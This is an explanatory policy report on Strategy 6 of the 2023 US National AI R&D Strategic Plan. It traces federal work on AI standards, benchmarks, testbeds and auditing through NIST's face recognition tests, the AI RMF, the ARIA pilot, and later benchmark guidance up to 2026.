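# Measuring and evaluating AI systems through standards and benchmarks: Strategy 6 of the 2023 US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

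## What Strategy 6 asked for in May 2023

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out the US government's priorities for the AI research it funds. The first edition came out in 2016 and the second in 2019. The third, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), followed in May 2023. The Council is the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and its Select Committee on AI issued this edition. Ten of the 27 people on the writing team worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's agency for measurement and standards.

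The plan contains nine strategies. Strategy 6 is about measurement, specifically how a buyer, an official or a member of the public could check a claim that an AI system is accurate, safe or fair.

The plan's stated purpose is to coordinate federal research spending, and it places no duty on companies. Its introduction leaves regulation and governance to other documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide NIST published that January. Every "should" in Strategy 6 is therefore advice to agencies about what to fund or organise.

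A *standard* is an agreed document of requirements, definitions or procedures that different organisations can apply in the same way. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for federal work on AI standards, also requires in its formal definition that the parties reach consensus and that a recognised body approve the text. In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and federal agencies contribute to them and use them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI systems. A *testbed* is a controlled environment for testing systems, often with data that outsiders cannot otherwise use.

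The last term is *TEVV*, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation, NIST's collective name for checking that a system works and suits its purpose. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), the second edition, defines verification as establishing that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation as establishing that it meets the user's operational needs. For example, a route planner built to find the shortest road passes verification if it always does so, but it fails validation for an ambulance crew that needs the fastest road.

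### How the strategy grew from 2016 to 2023

Most of Strategy 6 dates from the 2016 edition of the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. That edition had four lines of effort, covering standards, benchmarks, testbeds and engaging the AI community. The 2019 edition added a new introduction and reprinted the four almost word for word. The 2023 edition revised them and added a fifth, on auditing and monitoring.

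| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of effort | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Listed subjects for new standards | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Measures a benchmark may give | Quantitative | Quantitative | Quantitative, qualitative or mixed |
| Secured testbeds on government data | "Could" | "Could" | "Should" |
| AI standards in procurement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning that trustworthiness benchmarks lag | No | Yes | Yes |
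| Federal catalogue of approved tests | No | No | Yes |
| Line on auditing and monitoring | No | No | Yes |

The line about auditing was new to this series of plans, but the government had raised the subject before. In August 2019, NIST listed tools for accountability and auditing, benchmarks, and testbeds among the things needed alongside AI standards.

The change of emphasis is clearer in a smaller edit to the list of subjects for standards. In 2016 and 2019 the list included "performance", meaning accuracy, reliability, robustness, accessibility and scalability. The 2023 plan replaced it with "functionality and trustworthiness", which covers safety, privacy, interpretability and bias, and the tradeoffs among them. The plan also asked for evaluations of AI's wider social effects, and for people from underrepresented communities to help develop the standards and benchmarks.

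### Why the writers thought tests had fallen behind

The main finding of Strategy 6 is that work on AI standards had outpaced the launch of new benchmarks, especially for trustworthiness. The National Science and Technology Council found few benchmarks that measured whether a system protects privacy or treats groups of people alike. It found many more that measured how fast hardware and software run or how well an algorithm does its task, for instance how often a classifier raises a false alarm.

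A standard can require fairness or robustness even when there is no agreed way to test for it. Each supplier then chooses its own evidence, so a buyer cannot compare two suppliers who both claim to comply. The Council wanted claims of trustworthiness to be "verifiable and certifiable", which requires a common test.

The evidence for the diagnosis is mixed. The sentence dates from 2019, and the 2023 plan repeats it with only the opening words "Since 2016" removed. Neither edition counts standards or benchmarks. NIST supported half of the diagnosis in an undated draft on AI measurement, where it noted that its own evaluations had typically measured accuracy and robustness and that other properties had long seemed outside the field's concern. The other half has weaker support. In its 2019 standards plan, NIST reported that standards bodies were only beginning to consider trustworthiness, and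 it doubted whether the science was yet good enough to write standards provisions on societal and ethical issues. Standards committees were therefore busy, but they had not finished much work on trustworthiness for benchmarks to catch up with.

NIST also warned in that plan that a standard written too early can lock in an immature technology, while one written too late may come after the market has committed to something else. Strategy 6 opens its first line of effort with a call to hasten standards development, and it addresses the risk of acting too early only by asking for flexibility to avoid "rigid lock-in".

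### The five lines of effort

The first line, on standards, covers 13 subjects, from software engineering and security to traceability, which means keeping a record of how people built and tested a system. The Council wanted precise common definitions of words such as "autonomy" and "explainability", and cited ISO/IEC 22989:2022, an international standard for AI terminology, as a model. It also asked for research into the harms of AI applications, so that risk ratings, certification and insurance would become feasible.

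Two of the requests are more specific. The Council wanted standard methods for impact assessments, which are studies of whom a system might harm, because an organisation free to choose its own method can use the assessment to hide the harm. It also wanted developers to document their hardware and training so that others could work out the environmental impact. It cited a study in which the estimated carbon footprint of one large language model nearly doubled once the estimate included equipment manufacturing and idle power.

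The Council asked for research on benchmarks that test for more than accuracy on "independent and identically distributed" data. In this usual laboratory setup, test examples are drawn at random from the same source as the training examples. A system can score well on such a test and then do badly in a hospital with different scanners or patients. The Council therefore wanted testers to describe how a system performs under different conditions of use, so that operators could avoid using it where it fails. It also wanted test data to be updated over time, and human evaluators to be used alongside numerical scores.

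The line also calls for metrics that fit the use. The Council gives the example of an AI system that helps maintain equipment, where repair times and the share of time the equipment is available are more informative than the accuracy of the predictions. For example, suppose a factory has 1,000 machines and 20 are about to fail. A model that always predicts "no failure" is 98% accurate but prevents no downtime.

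Suppose a second model flags 60 machines, including 15 of the 20 that are about to fail. Its 45 false alarms and 5 missed failures add up to 50 errors, so it is only 95% accurate. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, looks poor at 25%. If a breakdown stops a machine for 40 hours, an inspection for 1 hour and a planned repair for 4 hours, the factory loses 20 × 40 = 800 hours with the first model. With the second, it loses 5 × 40 = 200 hours to breakdowns, 60 to inspections and 15 × 4 = 60 to planned repairs, for a total of 320.

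However, the ranking depends on the factory. If each inspection took 9 hours, the second model's total would also be 800 hours and the two would tie. The designer of a public benchmark does not know how long inspections take at every site. A metric that closely fits one use is hard to standardise for all uses, and Strategy 6 asks for both standard metrics and metrics fitted to particular uses without explaining how to reconcile them.

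The Council's most concrete request in this area was for the federal government to validate evaluations created by independent researchers and collect them into a catalogue of approved tests for AI models in development and in use. A hospital or small agency could then choose a test that the government had already validated.

Federal agencies hold large amounts of sensitive data that they cannot hand out. The Council said they should set up testbeds, which are secured and curated environments where academic and industrial researchers can run experiments on the data, share models and methods, and check one another's results. The plan's case for testbeds rests on a quotation from what it calls "one recent report", a 2015 study of cybersecurity experiments that all three editions quote. The 2023 edition strengthened the request by changing "could" to "should", but the wording around it had hardly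 changed in seven years.

**Engaging the AI community.** Taking part in standards work costs money, and organisations do it when they expect a benefit. The Council proposed that agencies create one by putting AI standards into their requests for proposals, which would give companies that want the contracts a reason to adopt the standards and help write them. The Council also asked for better ways for agencies to test AI that runs on a supplier's cloud servers, where they cannot inspect the software. It added that benchmarks must include a method for establishing "ground truth", the correct answers that testers use to score a system.

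The new line on **auditing and monitoring** is a single paragraph. It covers technical risks, such as poor reliability, and risks that arise between a system and the people around it, such as bias. The Council conceded that many research questions about auditing were unresolved and that scale was a growing problem, because the number of AI systems was rising faster than the number of people who could examine them. It asked for auditing techniques that scale, new tools for qualitative analysis, enough trained people, and institutions able to carry out audits and respond to them. The heading mentions standards for auditing, but the paragraph doesn't describe any or specify who should audit whom, how often, or against what criteria.

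### Two precedents: search engines and faces

Strategy 6 was written with two federal successes in mind, both run by NIST. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) began in 1992 to evaluate systems that search large collections of text. Participants run their systems on the same data, provided by NIST, so their results can be compared. According to NITRD, more than 250 groups had taken part by 2016, and the test data had been credited with reviving research on information retrieval.

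The second precedent is NIST's testing of face recognition, which started in 1993 and later became the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes how it works. Developers send NIST their algorithms as compiled software, which keeps the inner workings secret. NIST runs each algorithm on photographs that it withholds from developers so that they cannot tune their software to them.

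In 2018, NIST exactly repeated a test from 2013 in which an algorithm had to find a person among police photographs of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm of 2013 failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches, while the best of 2018 failed in 0.23%. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best algorithm of 2013, but the weakest algorithms still failed in more than half of searches in some scenarios, so buyers had good reason to consult the results.

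The same test also supports the point about metrics, because the error rate that matters depends on who is using the system. An investigator with one photograph can look through a list of candidates by hand, but a licensing office that checks tens of thousands of photographs a day has to set a threshold and look only at strong matches. On a gallery of 12 million people, Microsoft's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. It missed the right person in 15.8% of searches when the threshold was set to allow a false match in only one of every thousand searches for people not in the gallery.

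The testing measured the improvement, but it is harder to tell how much of it the testing caused. NITRD said the testing had contributed greatly. Grother and colleagues wrote that public evaluations had fostered progress, but they attributed the gains from 2013 to 2018 to developers' adoption of deep convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning that came from elsewhere.

NIST has also used the programme to measure bias. In December 2019 it published results for nearly 200 algorithms tested on more than 18 million images, and most of the algorithms differed in accuracy between demographic groups. Strategy 6 called this kind of trustworthiness benchmark scarce.

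The programme is still running. In 2023 NIST divided it into one part that tests recognition and another that tests image analysis, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page describes continuous testing, with one submission allowed every four months in the main tracks. The tests stopped for just over a month in 2025 and resumed that September, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. By March 2026 Biometric Update counted more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. In October 2026 NIST began requiring newcomers to reach a minimum score on that test before entering the harder one-to-many search, as Singal reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition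 evaluation* (2026).

Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that the demographic differences were still present in the September 2026 results, almost seven years after NIST's first large report on them. Publishing a measurement informs buyers and developers, but it does not oblige anyone to eliminate the differences. Face recognition is also unusually easy to test because two photographs either show the same person or they do not, whereas testers have no comparable ground truth for whether a system is "fair" or "interpretable".

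### Owners, money and deadlines

Strategy 6 is clear about what is missing but vague about who should supply it. The National Science and Technology Council assigned the catalogue of approved tests to "the federal government", the secured testbeds to "federal agencies", and audit capacity to government and industry together. None of the requests has a budget or a deadline.

The plan also offers few measures of success. It ends with a list of proposed metrics for the reports on federal AI research that agencies update every three years. Most of these metrics count money, scholarships or users of shared computing. Only one, the number of federally supported testbeds in a public inventory, bears directly on Strategy 6. That number could rise even if no outside researcher gained access to sensitive government data. The plan proposes no metric for the catalogue, procurement or auditing.

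The plan could hardly have set budgets, because it spans many agencies and Congress decides what they may spend. It could more easily have named a lead agency. In 2019, NIST had recommended that a specific subcommittee of the Council appoint a Standards Coordinator, and had listed what that person should collect and share. Strategy 6 does mention one task with a clear owner, developing the AI RMF, but Congress had given NIST that job, and NIST had finished the first version four months before the plan came out.

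## The Risk Management Framework and the first attempt to measure trustworthiness, 2023 to 2025

Strategy 6 calls for tests of trustworthiness. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF, 2023) contains the government's fullest account of what trustworthiness means. NIST wrote the framework for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI, in any sector.

NIST divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Take a hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. Under Govern, it decides who is responsible for AI and what rules they follow. Under Map, it works out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as a wrong dose. Under Measure, it tests how often these problems happen and how serious they are. Under Manage, it decides whether to fix the chatbot, restrict it or drop it.

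The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest, since a chatbot that gives wrong drug doses is untrustworthy even if it protects patients' records well. The seven characteristics cover safety, privacy, interpretability and bias, which the 2023 plan listed as subjects for standards.

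Measure is the function closest to Strategy 6. It has four parts: the organisation chooses methods and metrics, evaluates the system for the seven characteristics, tracks risks over time, and checks whether its measurements are working. The organisation starts with the most significant risks from the Map stage and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide to applying the framework to the largest models, warns against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure. For risks without a good numerical measure, it recommends qualitative methods such as impact assessments and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules.

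NIST acknowledged that there was no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for risk and trustworthiness. A developer and the company that deploys its model may use different metrics, and the developer may not disclose its own. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. People can game a metric or rely on it for things it was not meant to measure. If an AI system replaces human work, the evaluator also needs to know how well people did that work, which is hard to establish when people and machines do it differently. NIST added that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

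The framework sets no pass marks, because NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance within the law and the rules of its sector. Two hospitals could both follow the framework, find that 2% of the same chatbot's answers are wrong, and reach opposite decisions about using it. They could also test it with different questions, which would make their error rates impossible to compare.

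The framework relies on organisations to find suitable tests for the properties it lists. This is reasonable for a guide that has to serve every industry, but it doesn't solve the problem in Strategy 6, which calls for common tests of those properties. NIST plans a formal review of the framework by 2028, although in 2025 the White House instructed it to revise the text.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), leaks of private data, harmful bias, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST drew on the profile in its first large attempt to measure such risks.

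### How ready the standards were

That same month, NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) sorted possible subjects for standards by how urgent they were and how mature the science was. It put some testing methods in the top group, "urgently needed and ready". NIST thought there was enough research to standardise tests for bias and some general methods, such as ways to show that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It thought red teaming and evaluations of how AI affects people in realistic settings needed more study first.

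The next group, which needed more scientific work, included shared test datasets and conformity assessment, the procedures for checking that a product meets a standard. Conformity assessment was in this group because nobody can check a product against a standard that does not exist. Interpretability was even further off.

This ranking is awkward for Strategy 6, which aimed to make claims of trustworthiness certifiable. Certification requires conformity assessment and usually common test data, and 14 months after the plan came out, NIST judged that neither was ready. NIST also wrote that guides to good processes, such as the AI RMF, were especially important while metrics were missing.

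Even the mature work on testing standards moved slowly. NIST cited its own evaluation document, AI 200-2, as part of the groundwork for these standards, but had not yet published it. NIST opened a draft with that number, the TEVV-Athlon framework, for comment in August 2026. NIST (2025) outlined a general standard on TEVV. The outline proposes a guide to designing suitable tests for a particular system, so it too would leave much of the choice of metric to the user.

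It is also unclear how much AI standards help. Lane (2024), in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a concept paper written for NIST, reported that there was no formal or shared method for measuring whether they promote innovation and trust. Most standards bodies do not track what happens to a standard after they finish it. Comparing firms that adopt a standard with firms that do not would be misleading, because adoption is voluntary and the two groups probably differed beforehand. Lane suggested following firms before and after a standard appears, with a carefully chosen comparison group. The government therefore had no agreed way to check the benefit assumed in Strategy 6's call for faster work on standards.

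### The ARIA pilot

In 2024 NIST announced a research programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), its most direct attempt to supply the missing measurements. NIST described ARIA as a partial response to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI.

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) argued that accuracy is a poor guide to risk, because a system can do its task well and still cause harm, depending on who uses it and what they do with its answers. In the programme, NIST would therefore watch people use AI systems under controlled conditions and record what went wrong.

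ARIA began with a pilot, ARIA 0.1, in late 2024. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to the pilot's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). All seven were chatbots built on large language models.

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

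| Scenario | What the chatbot had to do | Risk it stood for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a given episode | Giving out dangerous or private information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits a person's diet, allergies and preferences | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Confabulation |

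A chatbot broke the rules if it released forbidden content or withheld content it should have given, so it could not pass by refusing every question.

Results on the stand-ins may not carry over well to the real risks. A developer may have trained a model thoroughly to refuse questions about biological weapons but never trained it to protect the plot of *Friends*, so a leak in one case is weak evidence about the other. Schwartz and colleagues recognised the problem and said that each round of ARIA would have to establish whether its scenarios were valid.

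Every application went through three kinds of test. One of these, model testing, used a script of three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. The Meal Planner prompts asked for a July 4th barbecue and then changed the conditions, for example to suit a vegetarian or someone with nut allergies or coeliac disease.

In red teaming, volunteers tried to make the chatbots break the rules, for instance by getting Pathfinder to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran this part with NIST and opened it to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled.

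The third kind was field testing, in which people used the chatbots as they normally would, to plan a meal or a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators read 508 of the resulting dialogues and made 1,582 annotations, of which 964 concerned whether a risk had materialised. In the pilot report, NIST (2025) gives their answers on whether a chatbot had violated a guardrail, meaning one of the rules about what to release and what to withhold:

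| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

Calibration is the step in which annotators compare their judgments and try to agree. In Schwartz and colleagues' procedure, the annotators meet regularly to discuss difficult cases, and a formal review resolves disagreements by consensus. If they cannot agree, NIST keeps the separate answers instead of taking a majority vote, because the disagreement may be informative.

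Among the yes-or-no answers, the share of violations fell from 29% (185 of 630) to 18% (49 of 267) in the final answers. Part of that fall may come from a change in which dialogues the figures cover, since at least 241 of the 508 dialogues have no final yes-or-no answer. Many of the dialogues were deliberate attacks, so neither percentage is a failure rate for everyday use. Much also depends on human judgment. Even with training and written rules, ARIA's annotators recorded 111 times that they could not tell whether a violation had occurred.

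### How Meal Planner scored 6.30

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes its structure as a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, and each level summarises the one below it until a single number remains at the top. A developer can use the tree to trace a bad score down to the answers that caused it. NIST's Mark Przybocki said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often insufficient for systems this complex.

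The published scores for one Meal Planner application show how the calculation works. Model testing produced five items, covering basic functioning (9.00), the quality of responses (7.00), guardrail violations (5.33), out-of-date information (4.24) and a further measure of usefulness (5.95). Their average is

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) ÷ 5 = 6.30.

For red teaming, the annotators' score of 3.74 and the red teamers' own score of 3.05 average to 3.39. For field testing, the two scores of 3.56 and 2.03 average to 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three results, 6.30. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that NIST took means or medians at the lower levels and the maximum at the top.

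NIST published scores for two other applications. The last row of the table below shows what each overall score would have been if NIST had averaged at the top level too.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (maximum) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
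| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Taking the maximum prevents good results in some kinds of test from offsetting a serious weakness in another. That is often sensible for safety, as a car with a steering fault is dangerous even if its brakes are good. But it also means one kind of test determines the overall score. If the developer of the Meal Planner application had cut its field-testing score from 2.80 to zero, the overall score would still have been 6.30.

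Taking the maximum also pushes scores up when measurements are noisy. Suppose a chatbot's true risk is 4 in all three tests, and each test independently gives 3 or 5 with equal probability. The overall score is 3 only if all three tests give 3, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it is 5, so the average overall score is 4.75 rather than 4.

This matters for Meal Planner because the smallest test determined its score. A single engineer typically ran the scripted prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues noted that the high scores came from small samples. They offered three explanations for the gap between model testing and field testing. Users may have missed faults that the annotators caught, the model may perform poorly on scripted prompts, or the script may not reflect how people plan meals. The pilot could not distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications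 for someone deciding whether to use the chatbot.

The TV Spoilers score of 4.29 has a different weakness. It came from field testing, and more than half of it reflects users' ratings. Users gave the chatbot middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, but a 0.0, the best possible score, on whether it had revealed spoilers. Annotators did record some guardrail violations in field testing, but much of the score comes from disappointing answers, and a buyer worried about leaks would have to look several levels down the tree to find that out.

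NIST warned against comparing the three overall scores, because each belongs to a different application doing a different task. The kinds of test also differed, with hostile users testing Pathfinder, ordinary users testing TV Spoilers and a script testing Meal Planner. NIST had no estimate of the uncertainty in any of the scores, so no one can tell whether a gap of one or two points would appear again in a second run. Greenberg and colleagues declined to rank the models for this reason.

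The scores also cover only validity and reliability, which together make up one of the framework's seven characteristics. The design document had set out four dimensions for the pilot, including safety and fairness. Meal Planner, the scenario that represented harmful bias, therefore produced no score for bias.

### No certificates, and no full evaluation

*Real World Matters*, a NIST presentation on ARIA, rules out using the programme for oversight, reporting or certification. Schwartz and colleagues added that NIST does not set thresholds in its evaluations, so ARIA would have had no pass mark even if the pilot had gone perfectly.

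Strategy 6 had asked for claims that were both verifiable and certifiable. ARIA addressed verifiability, which was the right place to start because a certificate based on the pilot's scores would have been worthless. Someone would still have had to turn a validated score into a requirement, and the 2023 plan did not assign that job to anyone.

The presentation scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025, with far more test sessions than the pilot. That evaluation seems not to have taken place. In June 2026 the programme's web page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from the pilot. NIST's publication list for Razvan Amironesei, the pilot report's first author, includes only one later ARIA document, a planning manual from September 2026 that describes the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation and reports no new results. The manual may help others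 run such evaluations, but the method still needs a larger trial to show whether its scores are stable.

### The unpublished CAMLIS report

A smaller exercise tested NIST's generative AI profile. In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner invited some of the best red teamers from the ARIA pilot to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia. Four developers had submitted models or applications, including one that generated video from text. Kennedy and colleagues write that the red teamers were to look for weaknesses in these products, working through six risk categories, and to judge whether the profile was a useful guide for finding them.

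Participants found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. WIRED, which reported on the unpublished study in August 2025, wrote that participants found some parts of the profile more useful than others and thought some of its risk categories were too poorly defined to apply in practice.

Testers must agree on which answers belong in a risk category before counting those answers can produce a meaningful number. This problem also fits a criticism that Kennedy and colleagues had set out to address, that popular lists of AI harms are too general to use until someone adapts them to a particular setting.

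The government never released the report. One of the report's authors confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hinted at a political reason by noting that the date was January 2025, the month the administration changed. The Decoder also reported political pressure. NIST's profile remained in use while the most detailed public-sector test of it stayed private, so outside researchers could not check which categories had caused the trouble.

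## New priorities and better benchmark statistics, January 2025 to spring 2026

NIST had just run the ARIA pilot when the administration changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order of October 2023 that had prompted ARIA. On 29 April NITRD asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 research plan, which it described as the previous administration's. The new plan was meant to cover three to five years and keep the United States dominant in AI. NITRD published 333 responses.

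In July 2025 the White House still described the new research plan as "forthcoming". Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House science office still had to produce an AI plan as of August 2026, and none seems to have appeared by December 2026. The 2023 edition, including Strategy 6, is therefore still the latest, although the officials now in charge of research policy want to replace it.

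### What the AI Action Plan kept and dropped

The administration set out its own priorities in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends more than 90 federal actions and keeps much of Strategy 6. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Strategy 6 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) |
| --- | --- |
| Research on measuring AI | Kept, under NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies |
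| Testbeds | Kept, with funding through Energy and the Science Foundation |
| Controlled access to sensitive federal data | Kept, through secure computing environments at the same two agencies |
| Faster work on standards | Kept, industry by industry, with NIST in the lead |
| Engaging the AI community | Kept, with meetings on evaluation at least twice a year |
| AI standards in procurement | Replaced by a rule that language models be "objective" and free from "top-down ideological bias" |
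| Catalogue of approved tests | Replaced by guidelines for agencies that run their own tests |
| Auditing and impact assessments | Absent from the section on evaluation |
| Bias between groups, environmental reporting | Absent from the section on evaluation |

The White House named an agency for nearly every task, which Strategy 6 had mostly not done. But the White House still attached no budgets to the items on evaluation, and among those items it set a timetable only for the meetings.

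Replacing the catalogue with guidelines matters most to small agencies, which now need staff who can choose and run a test themselves.

The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. It's unclear how much this would change. The instruction doesn't mention fairness, so NIST could keep that characteristic while rewriting the text around it. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work in slides for an advisory committee. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, updated on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework, and no revised version seems to have come out by December.

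Some of the measurements in the Action Plan are new. The White House wanted NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. It also wanted tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its role. The institute had written guidelines and "safety mechanisms" for the responsible design, use and governance of advanced AI, according to its *Guidelines* (2024). Lutnick told CAISI to develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards.

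It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new name follows a September 2026 executive order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is industry's main contact in government for testing, according to the mandate on its web page. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and represents the country abroad in opposing regulation it considers burdensome.

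This is much narrower than the idea of trustworthiness in Strategy 6. In the March 2026 slides, NIST assigned the work of changing how people measure trustworthiness to its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs ARIA. However, the centre's guidance on benchmarks is broader than its mandate suggests, because the same methods work for testing both chemistry knowledge and bias.

### The draft guide to running a benchmark

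On 30 January 2026 CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, but also for people who use test reports to decide what to buy. The guide has three stages.

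The evaluator starts by **defining the objective and choosing benchmarks** that fit it. A hospital considering a chatbot for patients might want to know how often it gives safe advice about medicines. A medical licensing exam is easy to obtain and score, but it tests medical knowledge, and its questions describe problems more clearly than patients do. The objective also determines which number to report. CAISI noted that evaluators assessing a serious risk may look at a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average.

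The next step is **implementing and running the evaluation**. The evaluator writes a protocol that fixes the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts at each question and the scoring method. CAISI gave the protocol four aims: results that are comparable between models, conditions that resemble real use, reasonable cost, and settings that bring out a model's best performance where the objective calls for that. These aims can conflict, because a prompt given to every model for the sake of comparison may suit one model better than another. CAISI also advised evaluators to track results and look for bugs, since an error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

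The last stage is **analysing and reporting the results**. Evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in a score, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total, and limit their claims to what the test supports. CAISI described releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

The guide is a sensible answer to part of Strategy 6, because two laboratories that follow it and publish their protocols can find out why their scores differ. They can still choose different benchmarks, so the guide does not create the common tests that the 2023 plan called for.

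Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by December. The centre has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of evaluation, releasing a draft in November on measuring uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Comments on that draft are open until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

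Other governments have built on the draft. In February 2026, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the list reflects much of CAISI's work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed a fuller guide when it met in Seoul in July.

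That guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, draws heavily on NIST's draft and adds advice for independent evaluators. It advises them to check automated scores against human judgments on a sample of answers, and to watch for benchmarks on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. The network warned that automation pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. This is a problem for Strategy 6 because the properties the strategy found least tested, such as fair treatment, are among the hardest to score automatically.

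### The objection from Princeton

Princeton University researchers approved of the three stages in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), but objected that the draft was mostly about capability, meaning how often a model succeeds. They wanted NIST to give equal weight to reliability because it is at the base of the AI RMF.

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds. Two agents can both succeed at 90% of tasks but differ in how predictably they fail. If one always fails at the same 10%, its owner can route those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at a different 10% each time, its owner cannot know which results to check.

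The Princeton researchers divided reliability into four parts:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request or a tool that stops responding.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- *Safety* is how much harm its failures cause.

Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when the same request was worded differently. Most could not identify which tasks they would get wrong. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

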